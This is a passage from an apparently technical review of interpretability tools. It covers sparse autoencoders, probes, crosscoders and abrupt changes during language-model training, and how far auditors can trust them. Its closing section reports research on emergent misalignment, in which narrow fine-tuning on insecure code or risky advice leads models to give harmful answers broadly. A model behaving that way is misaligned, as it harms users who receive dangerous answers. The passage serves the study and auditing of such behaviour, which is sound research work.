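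Bal concludes that better training can't remove this failure, because a better SAE only learns the shared direction more precisely, but the results don't quite establish that. An entry with a positive coefficient can't rebuild a feature that points the other way, so the SAE either rebuilds feature 8 from other entries or fails to rebuild it. Bal doesn't report which. If another entry points along feature 8 and responds to it, the failure comes from a matching rule that ignores the sign, and the SAE itself would be a usable monitor.

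Bal attributes many of the degraded SAE's inert matches in the first run to a different cause, which is that the matched entry is repeatedly too small to be among the k largest that are selected. Such an entry can be very close to the cutoff. In the repeat run, rounding differences between Linux and Windows determined whether one feature was counted, even though the code was the same.

Nobody has tested whether the change from one arrangement to another causes inert matches, but a model studied by Elhage and colleagues suggests a way to do so. With five equal features and two dimensions, the model's best arrangement is a pentagon. When they made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement became two opposed pairs, which left out the rare feature. Training often ended in the worse arrangement, so the same settings can produce either one near this threshold. Training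 SAEs on both kinds of network would show whether inert matches appear only in those with opposed pairs.

### A small check on GPT-2

Bal also ran the tests on a published SAE for one layer of GPT-2. This model has no known list of true features, so Bal chose 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping, and wrote eight prompts that expressed each concept and eight that did not. Bal used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the concept's direction, and lowered the required cosine similarity to 0.5 because these directions are only estimates.

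Seven of the 83 concepts passed, and one of the seven was inert. With so few cases, this rate of 14 per cent is only weak evidence about SAEs for language models in general. A single dictionary entry was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The dictionary may have too few separate entries, or the overlap may come from the rough method of estimating directions.

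### Reading neurons and probes

When there are more features than neurons, a network can't give each feature its own neuron. But a neuron that responds to several features isn't enough to show that the network is in superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two orthogonal features in a layer with two neurons can be rotated by 45°, so that each neuron responds to both features even though their directions are still orthogonal.

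Probes have a different problem, which is easiest to see in the example with two features in one dimension. If the network stores only the first feature, a linear probe can predict it perfectly but cannot predict the second at all. If the network stores h = x₁ − x₂, the best linear prediction of either feature explains exactly half its variance, however rare the features are, because the other feature contributes half the variance of h. A readout with a ReLU explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about 95 per cent at p = 0.05.

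The probe's measured accuracy depends on what the researcher asks of it:

| Probe, at p = 0.05 | First feature, stored alone | First feature, in an opposed pair | Second feature, dropped | Second feature, in an opposed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by a linear prediction | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a yes-or-no classifier | 100% | 99.75% | 95% | 99.75% |

The classifier reports the first feature when h is above 1/2 and the second when h is below −1/2. It is wrong only when both features are active. For the dropped feature, it reaches 95 per cent accuracy by always reporting the feature as inactive. When the network moves from one arrangement to the other, the linear score for the first feature halves, while the classifier's accuracy hardly changes. In this example, the new arrangement lowers the linear score without making the feature much harder to detect.

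No tool that reads only this layer can detect certain combinations of features. When two opposed features are equally active, they cancel, and the activation is the same as when both are absent. Shi and colleagues show that three features 120° apart also cancel when all three are equally active. Tests that present one feature at a time, such as Bal's ablation tests, can't reveal these failures.

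## When a sparse autoencoder reconstructs well but finds the wrong features

An SAE can fail even when the network stores its features in a recoverable way. Under some of its own training settings, the SAE reconstructs the activations almost perfectly from directions that match few of the true features.

### Reading features from a known dictionary

Suppose a network has m features, each with a direction in an activation space of n dimensions, and only s features are active on any input. The activation is y = Φx, where the columns of Φ are the directions and x lists the feature values, most of which are zero. If m is larger than n, infinitely many lists x give the same y. *Compressed sensing* is the theory of when we can still recover the sparse x from y.

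The standard method picks the x with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reproduce y. Levine states a theorem by Candès that guarantees this is the true x if Φ roughly preserves the length of every vector with at most 2s non-zero entries. A random Φ almost certainly does so once n exceeds a constant times s log(m/s). For 256 features with eight active at a time, s log(m/s) is 8 × ln 32, or about 28. A 64-dimensional space has more than twice that many dimensions, which is enough unless the constant is large.

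The boundary between success and failure is a phase transition. In a large system, the method nearly always succeeds on one side of a sharp threshold and nearly always fails on the other. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, credit Donoho and colleagues with predicting this threshold in 2009.

### When the dictionary is unknown

Compressed sensing assumes that we know Φ, but an auditor has only the activations and must infer both the directions and the feature values. According to Levine, the data determine the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its columns, if the feature values are exactly sparse and the active features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Features in real networks tend to occur together, which breaks the second condition. Even when the data do determine the dictionary, training may not find it.

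Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the true features. For example, a dictionary for 64-dimensional activations could have two entries per coordinate, one pointing in each direction. Since yᵢ = ReLU(yᵢ) − ReLU(−yᵢ), these 128 entries reconstruct every activation exactly, whatever the true features are. The only sign that the features are wrong is that 64 entries are active at a time instead of eight. An SAE therefore relies on its sparsity penalty to rule out such solutions.

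### A test with 165 combinations of settings

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a test that Levine's Math for AI Safety agenda specifies as an open problem. The data are built from 256 features, each a random direction in 64 dimensions. Each feature is active with probability 1/32 and, when active, has a value between 1 and 2.

The features also form 128 parent-child pairs. In a *nested* pair, the child can be active only when the parent is, much as "dog" implies "animal". The *nesting fraction* γ is the share of pairs that are nested.

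The SAE computes its coefficients as c = ReLU(Wy + b) and rebuilds the activation as Ψc, where the columns of Ψ are dictionary entries of length 1. Training minimises the average of

½‖y − Ψc‖² + λ Σ cⱼ

over 262,144 examples. The full grid has eleven nesting fractions, five penalties λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 and three dictionary sizes (128, 256 and 512 entries). This makes 165 combinations, each with 20 random starting points.

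The agenda defines three outcomes:

- *Recovery*: every true feature has its own dictionary entry, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.
- *Merging*: an entry lies within a distance of 0.05 of a positive combination of two features and has a cosine of at most 0.9 with each of them.
- *Splitting*: two or more entries match the same feature with a cosine of at least 0.95.

By a rough calculation, the objective favours the true features only weakly. Without nesting, an SAE that always outputs zero has a loss of about 9.3. At the strongest penalty, the coordinate dictionary described above has a loss of about 0.27, and the true dictionary with the true coefficients has a loss of 0.12. An SAE can therefore get about 98 per cent of the true dictionary's improvement over always outputting zero without finding any of the true features.

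### Neither recovery nor merging

The protocol requires every update to use the whole dataset, which is slow, so Plascencia ran ten of the 165 combinations this way. None of the 200 runs recovered the dictionary, and none merged two features. The reconstruction error was at most about 0.1 per cent of the error from always outputting zero. But for the typical true feature, the closest dictionary entry had a cosine of only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings, while random entries would give about 0.34. The codes had 10 to 28 times the true density of active entries.

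Plascencia calls this outcome the *diffuse phase*. At least one true feature had a match in 44 of the runs, and there were 215 matches out of a possible 51,200. Plascencia therefore overstates the results in concluding that no entry is close to any true feature.

With half the pairs nested and 256 entries, the penalty had the following effect:

| Penalty λ | Median cosine of closest entry | Features with a cosine of at least 0.90 | Density of codes, relative to the truth |
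|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.47 | 2.2 of 256 | 13.2 times |
| 0.0003 | 0.51 | 9.6 | 12.4 times |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 15.4 | 12.8 times |
| 0.003 | 0.73 | 23.1 | 19.0 times |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.0 | 20.1 times |

The best penalty is inside the tested range, so a stronger one would not have fixed the SAE. Plascencia suggests that the decline at 0.01 comes from shrinkage, in which the penalty makes active coefficients too small. Shi and colleagues trace this weakness to the design of the plain SAE, where the same number determines both whether an entry is active and how much it contributes to the reconstruction.

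Oddly, the codes get denser as the penalty rises. This may be partly because the measure counts any coefficient above 10⁻⁸, so a code with a few large values and many negligible ones counts as dense.

A larger dictionary helped more. At λ = 0.001, going from 256 to 512 entries raised the share of matched features from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent, or about nine features per run. Splitting also appeared in five of the 20 runs.

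The absence of merging is weaker evidence than the absence of recovery, because the test for merging is stricter. An entry counts as a match if it is within about 18° of a true feature, but as a merger only if it is within about 3° of the plane containing two features. An entry that combined a parent and child with small amounts of other features would fail the merging test.

### Longer training, a different optimiser and the effect of nesting

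Plascencia tested two ordinary explanations for the diffuse phase, using the best penalty from the table. The first was that training had stopped too early, but doubling training from 200,000 to 400,000 updates raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729.

The second was the use of the whole dataset for each update. Plascencia retrained the SAEs with random batches of 4,096 examples, as is normal in practice, and the median cosine was 0.739. This version was 64 times faster, which made it practical to run the full grid. Again, none of the 3,300 runs showed recovery or merging. A third of these runs could not have recovered the dictionary, because they had 128 entries for 256 features. In the other 2,200, no combination of settings matched more than 4.6 per cent of features on average.

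Nesting made little difference to the best average share of matched features, which was 4.6 per cent with no nesting and 4.5 per cent with every pair nested. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of nesting, because nesting also makes child features rarer. A nested child can be active only when its parent is, so it is active in one example in 1,024 instead of one in 32. With full nesting, the average number of active features falls from 8 to about 4. Rarity makes a feature harder to learn, while having fewer active features makes each example easier to decompose. Either could mask an effect of nesting itself. A fair comparison would include independent features as rare as the nested children.

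All the runs used the same random draw of true directions and the same plain SAE design, without the common additions that revive unused entries. Every combination in the grid failed to recover the true directions, so the grid shows that the diffuse outcome is widespread under these conditions but does not locate a phase transition between recovery and failure.

### Why the best dictionary may merge features

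The agenda predicted merging because merging two nested features lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the parent and child have perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂, and each has the value 1 when active. When both are active, the true dictionary needs two coefficients of 1, which sum to 2. If the child's entry is (v₁ + v₂)/√2 instead, a single coefficient of √2, or about 1.41, reconstructs the same activation. When only the parent is active, both dictionaries need one coefficient of 1. The merged dictionary therefore reconstructs equally well with a smaller penalty.

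The result is *feature absorption*, in which the "animal" entry stays inactive on inputs about dogs because the "dog" entry already includes the animal direction. An auditor who used the "animal" entry to detect animals would miss every input about dogs.

Levine's agenda includes a proof that the best dictionary for two nested features has this form. The proof assumes the best possible coefficients for each example, so Plascencia's SAEs do not contradict it. Those SAEs had 256 features to find and an encoder that computes all the coefficients in one pass. Plascencia leaves open whether the difference comes from the encoder, the number of features, the finite dataset or the path of training.

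Zhang, Yuan and colleagues analyse merging among siblings, such as apple, banana and pear. Each child's direction is a shared "fruit" direction of length 1 plus a component of its own with length α. If k children are active and each active entry costs λ, representing them separately costs λk. Using only the shared direction costs λ for one entry and α²k in reconstruction error. The two costs are equal at

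λ = α²k/(k − 1).

With two active children and α² = 0.25, for example, the shared direction is cheaper once λ exceeds 0.5.

The formula agreed with the observed crossover to within 15 per cent in all 30 synthetic settings. This mostly checked the arithmetic, since it compared the same two strategies without training an SAE. Trained TopK SAEs switched near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept the shared direction alongside entries for individual children. So in small, highly structured problems, training can come close to what the theory of the best dictionary predicts.

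Absorption also occurs in SAEs for language models. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using words and word fragments sorted by first letter. In one SAE, the entry for an initial "s" missed 682 fragments that begin with "s", and 306 of them activated an entry for "st" instead.

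How often absorption happens depends on how sparse the SAE is. As the number of active entries increased, the probability of the parent's entry being active when the child's was active rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99. The SAE showed absorption at the first level, proper nesting at the second, and entries so broad that they covered unrelated concepts at the third.

### Conditions under which autoencoders succeed

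Other researchers have trained SAEs that do recover known features, as Bal did for the 22 features in a toy network. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) report larger tests with random directions. The table compares cases in which all features are equally frequent, except for the nested children in Plascencia's grid.

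| Test | Features (active at a time) | Dimensions | s ln(m/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plascencia | 256 (8 without nesting) | 64 | 28 | Plain SAE matches at most 4.6% of features on average |
| Choi and colleagues, smallest | 3,072 (60) | 768 | 236 | Average cosine 0.98 for plain and TopK SAEs |
| Choi and colleagues, largest | 12,288 (60) | 768 | 319 | Average cosine 0.37 for plain SAE, 0.18 for TopK |
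| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 (20) | 100 | 102 | TopK recovers 99.9% of features, three other designs almost none |

The compressed-sensing estimate does not predict which SAEs succeed. Plascencia's data and the largest problem in Choi and colleagues' study both have well over twice the estimated number of dimensions, yet the SAEs failed on both. Korznikov and colleagues' data have no more than the estimated number, but the TopK SAE found the directions.

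The other three designs in that study (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) failed on the same data, so the cause must lie in the SAEs. The three still explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations, which most researchers would consider a reasonable reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its hard limit on active entries allows fewer alternative solutions. That can't be the whole explanation, because TopK did worse than the plain SAE in Choi and colleagues' larger problems.

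In those problems, the TopK SAE's average cosine fell steeply, from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.81 with 6,144, 0.23 with 9,216 and 0.18 with 12,288. Random directions would give about 0.14. Of these results, this one comes closest to a threshold in the SAE's own accuracy, but four sizes are too few to distinguish a jump from a fast, smooth decline. The amount of data was also fixed, so in the larger problems the SAE saw each feature less often.

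Features are harder to recover when some occur much more often than others. When Korznikov and colleagues gave their features a wide range of frequencies, all four autoencoder designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Common concepts are therefore an unrepresentative test of recovery, as the strong neurons were in the teacher-student networks.

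### Bad coefficients and bad directions

An SAE can have the right directions and still output the wrong feature values, because its encoder computes them in a single pass. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) gives an example with two features in opposite directions. If their true values are 1.0 and 0.8, they mostly cancel, and an SAE with exactly the right directions outputs 0.2 and 0. Cui and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, full recovery is guaranteed only when features are so rare that almost no input contains two of them.

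Choi and colleagues measured how much of the failure comes from the encoder by keeping each trained dictionary fixed and searching for the best coefficients for each example separately. This raised the plain SAE's correlation with the true values from 0.83 to 0.98 in the smallest problem, but only from 0.16 to 0.17 in the largest, because the learned directions were wrong. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela and Joshi (2026) also found in their own experiments that a better encoder could not compensate for a badly learned dictionary.

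The encoder may still be responsible for the bad directions, since training updates the dictionary using the encoder's coefficients. Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a separate search for each example throughout training. They also corrected the shrinkage and penalised dictionary entries that were active together and pointed in similar directions. With these changes, recovery was nearly perfect in all 16 of their synthetic settings, so the activations contained enough information to recover the features.

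Applying the same method to Plascencia's data would show whether the diffuse phase comes from how plain SAEs are trained. The method takes more computation than a plain SAE, and Choi and colleagues have tested it only on small models.

### Comparison with random baselines

For a language model there is no list of true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether these measures can tell a trained SAE from one that is partly random. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in the usual way, and compared them with three restricted versions:

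- *Frozen decoder*: the dictionary entries keep their random starting directions.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the entries can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.
- *Frozen encoder*: the directions that determine when each entry is active stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the dictionary.

The soft-frozen version nearly matched the fully trained one. It explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for the fully trained version. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a language model could describe its entries, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting concepts from single entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same.

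However, this version is less random than it sounds, because the restriction leaves room for a great deal of learning. An entry with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

The fully frozen decoder is a stricter comparison. It explained only 58 per cent of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, well below the trained SAE's 0.72 to 0.74. But it matched the trained SAE at predicting concepts from single entries at one sparsity level, where both scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 entries to choose from, some will correlate with a given concept by chance, so a high score on this measure is almost no evidence that the directions are right. Reconstruction and causal editing do separate trained SAEs from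 truly random ones.

### Which features reappear across seeds

Another test that requires no ground truth is to train the same SAE several times from different random starting points and see which entries reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. They counted an entry as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had an entry whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of entries reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. With more training, the share of these unstable entries fell but levelled off at about 8 per cent.

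Removing the stable entries damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries responded mostly to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

As a group, though, the unstable entries occupied similar regions of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 reliably but learned different directions within the plane each time, so those entries reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An unstable entry may therefore reflect real structure that the SAE can't divide into the correct features.

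In one test, reproducibility was also a more reliable check on SAE features than automatic descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few entries were stable, but a language model could still describe many of the entries convincingly.

In synthetic tests, where the true answer was known, Choi and colleagues found that agreement between runs correlated strongly with recovery of that answer, at 0.90 for the directions and 0.99 for the coefficients. They add that agreement alone does not establish recovery.

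The cutoff used in the other experiments also supports that caution. At the best penalty in Plascencia's main test, more than half the true features had a dictionary entry with a cosine similarity above 0.7, but only about one per run had an entry above 0.95. A cutoff that is suitable for comparing runs can hide large errors in the directions of the learned features.

The plain design, which failed throughout Plascencia's grid, was the most reproducible on GPT-2. With about 62 active entries, 81 per cent of its entries were stable and 0.3 per cent were unstable. Plascencia reports that the final losses agreed closely across starting points, but doesn't say whether the dictionaries did. If they did, agreement between SAEs would be as misleading as it is for the narrow networks that memorise, whose neurons match each other but not the teacher's. The saved dictionaries from the 200 runs are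 public, so anyone could check this without training another SAE.

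## Abrupt changes inside language models during training

Researchers can retrain a small network hundreds of times with different settings, but doing this with a large language model is too expensive. Instead, they mostly study one training run at a time by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Each model comes with 154 checkpoints: step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step processes about two million tokens, which are words or fragments of words. There are no checkpoints between steps 256 and 512, or between 512 and 1,000, and several reported changes fall in or near these gaps.

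### Induction heads

The best-known abrupt change in language models is the formation of *induction heads*, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied in 34 transformers. An attention head is a unit that decides which earlier positions in the text to copy information from. An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "Durs" and "ley", and "Durs" has just appeared again. Two heads then work together:

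- A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the first "ley" carries the information that "Durs" came before it.
- The induction head, in a later layer, starts from the new "Durs", looks for a position that followed an earlier "Durs", finds "ley" and raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by showing each model a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, they checked which heads attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time.

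"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured *in-context learning* as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. A difference of 0.4 nats means that, on average, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss fell more steeply than before, leaving a visible bump in the loss curve. Models with only one layer showed none of these changes.

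The timing alone is weak evidence that the induction heads cause the improvement, especially for the large models, which had only about 15 checkpoints each. Olsson and colleagues also modified the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. With this modification, one-layer models learned to use context, and deeper models learned to do so sooner than they had without it. In small models without neuron layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training. They did not run this test on their largest models.

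They suggest that the real change might be a general ability to combine heads across layers, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms. This explanation can't account for the result in the modified one-layer models, which have no second layer of heads to combine, but it remains possible for large models.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes a similar change in small transformers trained on Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The models first give every symbol equal probability, then use the frequency of each symbol in the context, and then switch rapidly to the frequencies of pairs of consecutive symbols. The simpler solutions seem to delay the switch to pair frequencies.

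Olsson and colleagues did not measure a tool's accuracy across the change. They define induction heads by the same score they use to detect them, so the score cannot be checked against an independent standard. Their removal experiments do test causation, but before the change there are hardly any induction heads to remove.

### Following features across checkpoints

A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints, which avoids having to match entries between separately trained SAEs. Each entry has one coefficient per input, but its direction can differ between checkpoints. The sparsity penalty shrinks an entry's vector at checkpoints where the entry is not useful, so the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

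In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of two Pythia models (160 million and 6.9 billion parameters), using 32 checkpoints of each. Some features exist from random initialisation and gradually fade. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some slowly. Feature directions also change around that point. In the smaller model, a feature's direction before step 1,000 is nearly orthogonal to its direction afterwards. The direction then rotates more slowly, and at the end of training it still resembles the direction just after step 1,000.

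Ge and colleagues suggest that the model first learns how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and only then builds sparse features in superposition. In support, they found that the early loss approaches the lowest value achievable from these frequencies alone. They also applied the dimensionality measure from the toy models of superposition to the crosscoder's entries. The total across entries fell and then rose around the turning point, to about 70 per cent of the available dimensions in the smaller model. This total describes the crosscoder's entries, and nobody knows how closely they match the model's true features.

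In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, but most induction features appeared later, between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in a window that corresponds to roughly steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia, if the token counts carry over. The heads may form suddenly while the features that depend on them accumulate over a much longer period. However, the two studies used different models and definitions, so the difference in timing may be partly an artefact.

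Other studies find that concepts appear at particular times. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) uses SAEs and reports clear thresholds in both training time and model size for when concepts appear. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) finds that some features develop from detectors of individual word fragments into detectors of abstract groups, such as nouns derived from verbs. These changes continue even after accuracy on the task has levelled off, so a feature's label can become outdated without a visible change in the model's behaviour.

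Ge and colleagues checked their crosscoder by training probes at each checkpoint to predict whether a crosscoder entry was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the length of the entry's vector. Because the probes' training labels came from the crosscoder, this shows that the two tools are consistent with each other, but doesn't check either against an independent truth. Ge and colleagues also found that removing a few dozen entries could disrupt tasks such as subject–verb agreement at different checkpoints. This causally tests the entries' importance, but not whether researchers have labeled them correctly.

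### Whether a tool fitted at one checkpoint reads another

A crosscoder is trained on every checkpoint, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary SAE or probe would transfer from one checkpoint to another. If a feature's directions before and after step 1,000 are nearly orthogonal, a fixed direction from step 512 should detect almost nothing of that feature at step 2,000.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines the *readout*, the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token. An SAE fitted to the final readout of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model reconstructed that matrix well but failed on early checkpoints. The SAE took weights as input instead of activations, and the researchers measured reconstruction, so the result only suggests what would happen to an SAE that auditors use.

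Even fitting one dictionary jointly to several checkpoints is harder when they are far apart in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints. Replacing a model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss by less than 0.2 in most cases. When the checkpoints were far apart, the loss rose by about 0.35 and more dictionary entries went unused.

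Transfer looks much better late in training. *SAEPO* (2026) used an SAE trained on ordinary web text for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, and kept it fixed while reinforcement learning changed the model. On the same mathematics and code texts, the final models shared 94.3 to 97.1 per cent of their 1,000 most frequently active SAE entries with the base model. This overlap covers only common entries and does not establish that they meant the same thing before and after reinforcement learning.

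### When a probe and the model disagree

He and colleagues come closest to measuring a tool's accuracy across the early change. They used sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet ...", where the subject is known to be singular or plural, and trained a new probe on the last layer's activations at each checkpoint. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the probe was almost perfect by step 512, while the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance.

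The model chooses between "is" and "are" based on h·(w_are − w_is), where h is the activation and w_are and w_is are the readout's rows for those words. If the activations of singular and plural subjects differ only along a direction perpendicular to w_are − w_is, a probe can find the difference, but it doesn't affect the model's choice. The probe and the model's choice agree only after the activations or the readout change.

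He and colleagues combined six measures of change in the readout and found that it changed most between steps 512 and 1,600 in three sizes of Pythia. A similar peak in OLMo-2-7B, an open model from another developer, was not statistically distinguishable from chance. In the smallest Pythia model, they also trained probes to sort the readout's rows into 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy rose from 50 per cent at the start of training to 87 per cent at the end, and accuracy on 33 of the categories improved most between steps 128 and 1,000.

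These probes had outside labels, so their accuracy is a real measurement. But the researchers retrained them at every checkpoint, and the grammatical probe was already near its maximum accuracy when the readout began its main reorganisation. The results therefore show when information becomes readable, but not how badly a probe trained at an earlier checkpoint would perform at a later one.

The *logit lens* reads a model's activations through its readout, and using a readout from another checkpoint changes the result. On a set of agreement sentences, the one-billion-parameter model at step 1,000 chose the correct verb 80 per cent of the time with its own readout and 92.5 per cent with the final checkpoint's. When He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the original as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6 per cent. The improvement therefore depends on how the two readout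 matrices are oriented.

Another experiment tested whether the readout's learning rate affects the gap between what a probe could predict and what the model expressed. In models with 31 million parameters, only this rate was changed, to a quarter or four times its usual value. With a higher learning rate, the readout developed earlier and the gap closed sooner. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. This is evidence for the report's third claim in a limited case, where the "tool" is using the model's outputs to infer what it has learned. The experiment used one run per setting, and changing the readout's learning rate also altered the activations.

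### A phase diagram for language models

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, look at the geometry of whole documents instead of individual features. At each layer they compute two quantities for a document:

u = |δ|² / √(tr C²) and d_C = (tr C)² / tr C².

δ is the vector from the average activation in the other documents to the average in this one, C is the covariance matrix of the document's token activations, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first quantity, *document distinguishability*, grows as the document stands out more from the rest. The second, *document dimension* (d_C), is the effective number of directions in which its token activations vary. It equals k if they vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others.

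The diagram's two axes are u and d_C. A document's position on the diagram changes as it passes through the layers. In eight trained models from five families, documents typically ended near u = 1.08 and d_C = 117. The squared length of δ divided by tr C is u/√d_C, or about 0.1, so the distance from a document's average to the other documents is about a third of the distance from a typical token to that average.

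Song and colleagues compared the trained models with 156 networks with random weights. Most of the random networks drifted towards the edges of the diagram. The researchers call the central region the *working phase* and the surrounding region the *drifting phase*. They gave the trained and random groups equal weight, then drew the border according to which group supplied most of the nearby points.

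The regions overlap in a band along the border, which contains substantial shares of both groups, and eight of the random networks ended up mostly in the central region. Song and colleagues predict that the band will narrow in deeper networks. As with the map of the Clock and the Pizza, the border alone is not evidence of an abrupt change.

To follow the change in training, they used 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B and two main order parameters. One is the share of document states in the later layers that fall in the working region. The other is an *inertia coefficient* α, which measures how far a movement from one layer to the next carries over into the following layer:

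next movement = α × previous movement + F(position) + noise.

F is the average push at that position on the diagram. Between steps 256 and 512, the share jumped from almost zero to a large majority, and α fell from roughly 0.5 to near zero. A third measure, which tracks whether neighbouring paths converge, became positive without a jump.

The evidence for a phase transition comes from one training run and two neighbouring checkpoints, and a smooth change over 200 steps would look the same. The untrained model is also an exception, since 89 per cent of its late-layer states fall in the working region. Song and colleagues assign it to the drifting phase anyway, because its documents are still moving steadily in one direction. The first order parameter therefore can't identify the phase by itself.

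They measured only the network's internals across the change. They also trained probes to identify which of 96 documents a token came from, but in five finished models. Accuracy was higher where u/(√d_C + u) was larger. That ratio rises early in Pythia's training, which suggests that such probes would improve too. Running them on the same 19 checkpoints would test this.

### Several changes in one short period

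| Change | Model | Approximate step |
|---|---|---|
| Documents enter the working region (Song and colleagues) | Pythia-1.4B | 256 to 512 |
| Probe for subject number nears its ceiling (He and colleagues) | Pythia-6.9B | By 512 |
| Readout reorganises (He and colleagues) | Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B | 512 to 1,600 |
| Feature directions turn (Ge and colleagues) | Pythia-160M | Around 1,000 |
| Induction heads form (Olsson and colleagues) | Other transformers | 1,200 to 2,400, converted from tokens |

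All these changes happen in the first 2 per cent of Pythia's training, or the equivalent period in other models, so if a tool failed throughout that period, a researcher could not tell which change caused the failure. Pythia's learning rate also stops rising during this period, at step 1,430. Halving this warm-up in the 31-million-parameter models did not shift the typical time at which readout features peaked, but nobody has repeated the test in a larger model.

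An auditor normally receives a model long after this period, so the early changes matter mainly to someone who wants to validate a tool on cheap, briefly trained models and then use it on finished ones. For other auditors, a sudden change during fine-tuning matters more, because a developer may fine-tune a model after the tool was last tested.

### An abrupt turn during fine-tuning

In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) reproduced the effect with a rank-1 LoRA adapter. This method freezes the model's weights and adds the product of two learned vectors to a weight matrix, so researchers can track each vector's direction during training.

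*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) explains how Turner and colleagues measured a turn. For a vector v_t at step t, they computed the cosine of the angle between v_{t−5} − v_t and v_{t+5} − v_t. A vector moving in a straight line gives −1, a right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives 1. A sudden peak therefore marks a sharp turn in the vector's path during training, but doesn't measure how far the vector itself has rotated.

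According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Turner and colleagues found that the adapter learned directions for misalignment within a narrow window of steps, in models of several families and sizes. The change was visible in the parameters and in how misalignment scaled. But the paper also reports that Arnold and Lörch (2025) found a substantial delay between a peak in gradient size and the change in behaviour, so an internal change could give early warning of a behavioural one.

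Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the turn in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The cosine peaked near step 200 in the first phase. In the later phases, it rose and fell repeatedly without an isolated peak. They report that the peak did not coincide with a change in misaligned answers.

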